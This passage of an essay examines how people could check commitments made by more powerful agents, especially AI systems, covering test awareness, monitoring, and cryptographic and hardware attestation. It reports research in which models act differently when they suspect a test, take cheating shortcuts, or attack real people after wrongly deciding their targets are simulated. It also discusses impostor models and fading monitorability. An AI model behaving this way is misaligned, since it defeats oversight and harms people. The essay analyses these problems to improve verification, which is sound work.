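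The first half is sound, and it is close to Bagwell's point that a promise is worthless to its maker if the other side would have acted the same way without it. But hindsight helps an agent only if it can still choose after the check. If the AI had to put its payment out of its own reach before anyone inspected it, people would need to verify that it couldn't take the payment back, rather than inspect its mind. The averages a and b would then matter, and a moderately good inspection might be enough. It would be hard to keep the payment out of a superintelligence's reach, though, and Soares expects such an AI to manipulate or outwit its keepers long before the bargaining stage.

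The second half of Soares's dilemma applies only to weaker parties who make the stronger one. The Melians didn't make the Athenians, so reading their minds would not have enabled them to build kinder ones. Even for makers, checking can be easier than building, just as a reader can follow a proof they could never have found. People might understand the small part of a system that contains the commitment but not the rest, in which case they would have to show that this part governs the rest. For systems that are obscure throughout, as today's large AI models mostly are, the dilemma is hard to escape.

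### Who inspects whom

In the hitchhiker case, the driver reads the traveller, and in the running game, the stronger agent simulates the weaker one. Strong parties can check commitments this way more easily because they can demand access, inspect repeatedly and punish anyone who obstructs them. A weak party usually sees only what the strong one chooses to show it. It therefore helps if the party that is easier to read carries out its side of the deal last, as the weaker agent does when it pays only after being spared.

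That order stops working when power shifts in between, because whoever performs last will by then be stronger. The side that is stronger today should inspect before the shift, while it can still demand access, though what it sees may be out of date by the time the promise falls due.

A weaker party can learn a lot from a few inspections if it chooses where to look. Suppose a strong state declares 100 warehouses and hides weapons in 5 of them. A weaker rival that is allowed to open any 20, and picks them at random, has a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. This works only if the strong state can't move the weapons after learning which warehouses were picked, and the rival learns nothing about warehouses missing from the list.

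More powerful agents are not always better at reading others. A developer can copy an AI system, run it a thousand times from the same starting point, tell it a different story each time and record what happens inside it, but an AI system cannot do anything like this to a developer. If AI systems became more powerful than people, people might still be the better inspectors for a while.

### What tests of AI systems show

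Developers now put much effort into this kind of inspection. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits that stress a system to see where it fails. All of these methods rely on behaviour as evidence, and a system may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

AI models now commonly recognize that they may be being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a system behaves as its developers intend.

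Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to be loyal or to be an impostor that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If the impostor suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in the rest, one clean run raises the probability that the system is loyal from 50% to only 51%, while a hundred clean runs raise it to 98%. But a patient impostor would not misbehave every time it failed to suspect a test. If it waited for an opportunity that came up once in 10,000 runs, a hundred clean runs would leave the probability barely above 50%.

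A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, and the evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judging system connected signs of test awareness inside the model to a choice it made, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

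Another forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measures such an effect in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated on a task by taking a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tests one sentence in one artificial setting.

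By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen found that six models handled warnings and restrictions worse in tests than in comparable real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, 2026). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was right or wrong. So a tester can't assume that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than the test suggests.

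Suspicion can also make a system more dangerous. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This complicates proposals to protect people by making an AI doubt that its world is real, because an AI that expects no reward for mercy can use the same doubt as an excuse to cause harm.

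Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the system says it thought the situation was a simulation. Good behaviour by a suspicious system deserves less weight. cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behaving the same way whether or not one believes one is being tested. Test results from a system with this property would be much more informative, but testers would need a way to confirm that a system has it without relying on fooling the system.

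Even for an invariant system, tests would not establish a commitment, because they show only what the system does now, in situations that testers can stage. A promise to treat people well after a shift in power concerns a situation that nobody can stage convincingly, and perhaps a retrained successor that does not exist yet. The trend in monitoring isn't encouraging either. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

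### What cryptography and hardware can prove

Some methods prove facts about an agent's program instead of judging its character. The simplest uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from a file so that finding another file with the same string is infeasible. An agent can publish the fingerprint of its decision program now and reveal the program later, proving that it is the same one. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a hidden program has a stated property without revealing anything else about it. A weaker agent could in principle prove that its program pays whenever the other side spares it, while keeping secret the lowest offer it would accept.

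Neither method shows that the program in question is the one in charge. Specialized hardware comes closer. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip that shields a program and its data from interference, even by the computer's owner. The chip can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement that a particular program is running in a genuine protected area. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites work showing that this protection slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by at most 7%, which makes it practical for large AI models.

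Schlegel and Sun use this hardware for an unusual kind of commitment, a commitment to forget. In their example, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two successive days. The customer values each day's purchase at the same amount, somewhere between 0 and 1, which the shopkeeper doesn't know. A shopkeeper who remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day and doubles the price on the second for anyone who bought. Customers expect this, so many of them don't buy on the first day, and the shopkeeper earns an average total of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who provably forgets the customer overnight charges 0.5 each day and earns an average total of 0.5. The power to exploit customers costs the shopkeeper money, much as the English crown's power to default had made it harder for the crown to borrow.

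The same device could help when secrets stand in the way of a bargain. A seller of information can't let a buyer inspect it before paying, because the buyer would then already have it. But if the buyer runs an AI agent that will delete what it has seen unless they agree on a price, the seller can safely show the agent everything. Schlegel and Sun also imagine two countries whose generals inspect each other's forces, negotiate based on what they have seen, and then forget it. In the running game, the weaker agent could open its barn to an inspector that would forget the contents if the talks failed.

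Forgetting may leave some information behind. A general who remembers only that the talks broke down still has some evidence that the other army looked weak, because the talks might have succeeded if it had looked stronger. Forgetting also doesn't protect the barn's owner from force, since an agent that has forgotten what is in the barn can still break down the door.

The hardware has weaknesses of its own. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that recover secrets from protected chips by measuring how long operations take or which parts of memory a program uses. Attestation also requires trusting whoever makes the chips and holds the keys that sign the statements. A stronger agent that controls the manufacturer could have it sign false statements, so a weaker agent needs a manufacturer that the stronger one can't control, for the same reason that it needs an independent court.

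| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published fingerprint | The program revealed later is the one fixed earlier | Whether that program makes the agent's decisions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A hidden program has a stated property | Whether the property is the right one, and whether the agent uses the program |
| Attestation | A particular program is running on a genuine protected chip | What the program will do, what else the agent runs, and whether the chip or its maker is compromised |
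| One-time program, which can run only once and then deletes its secrets | Nobody can run it again to extract more | Whether a copy of the information exists elsewhere |

These methods work best for promises that a program can carry out by itself, such as releasing digital money or deleting a file. They are least effective where a weaker agent most needs them. Athens could have proved what orders it had given its fleet, but not that it had given no others. A proof about one program reassures the weaker agent only to the extent that the program controls the soldiers, machines or money that could be used against it.
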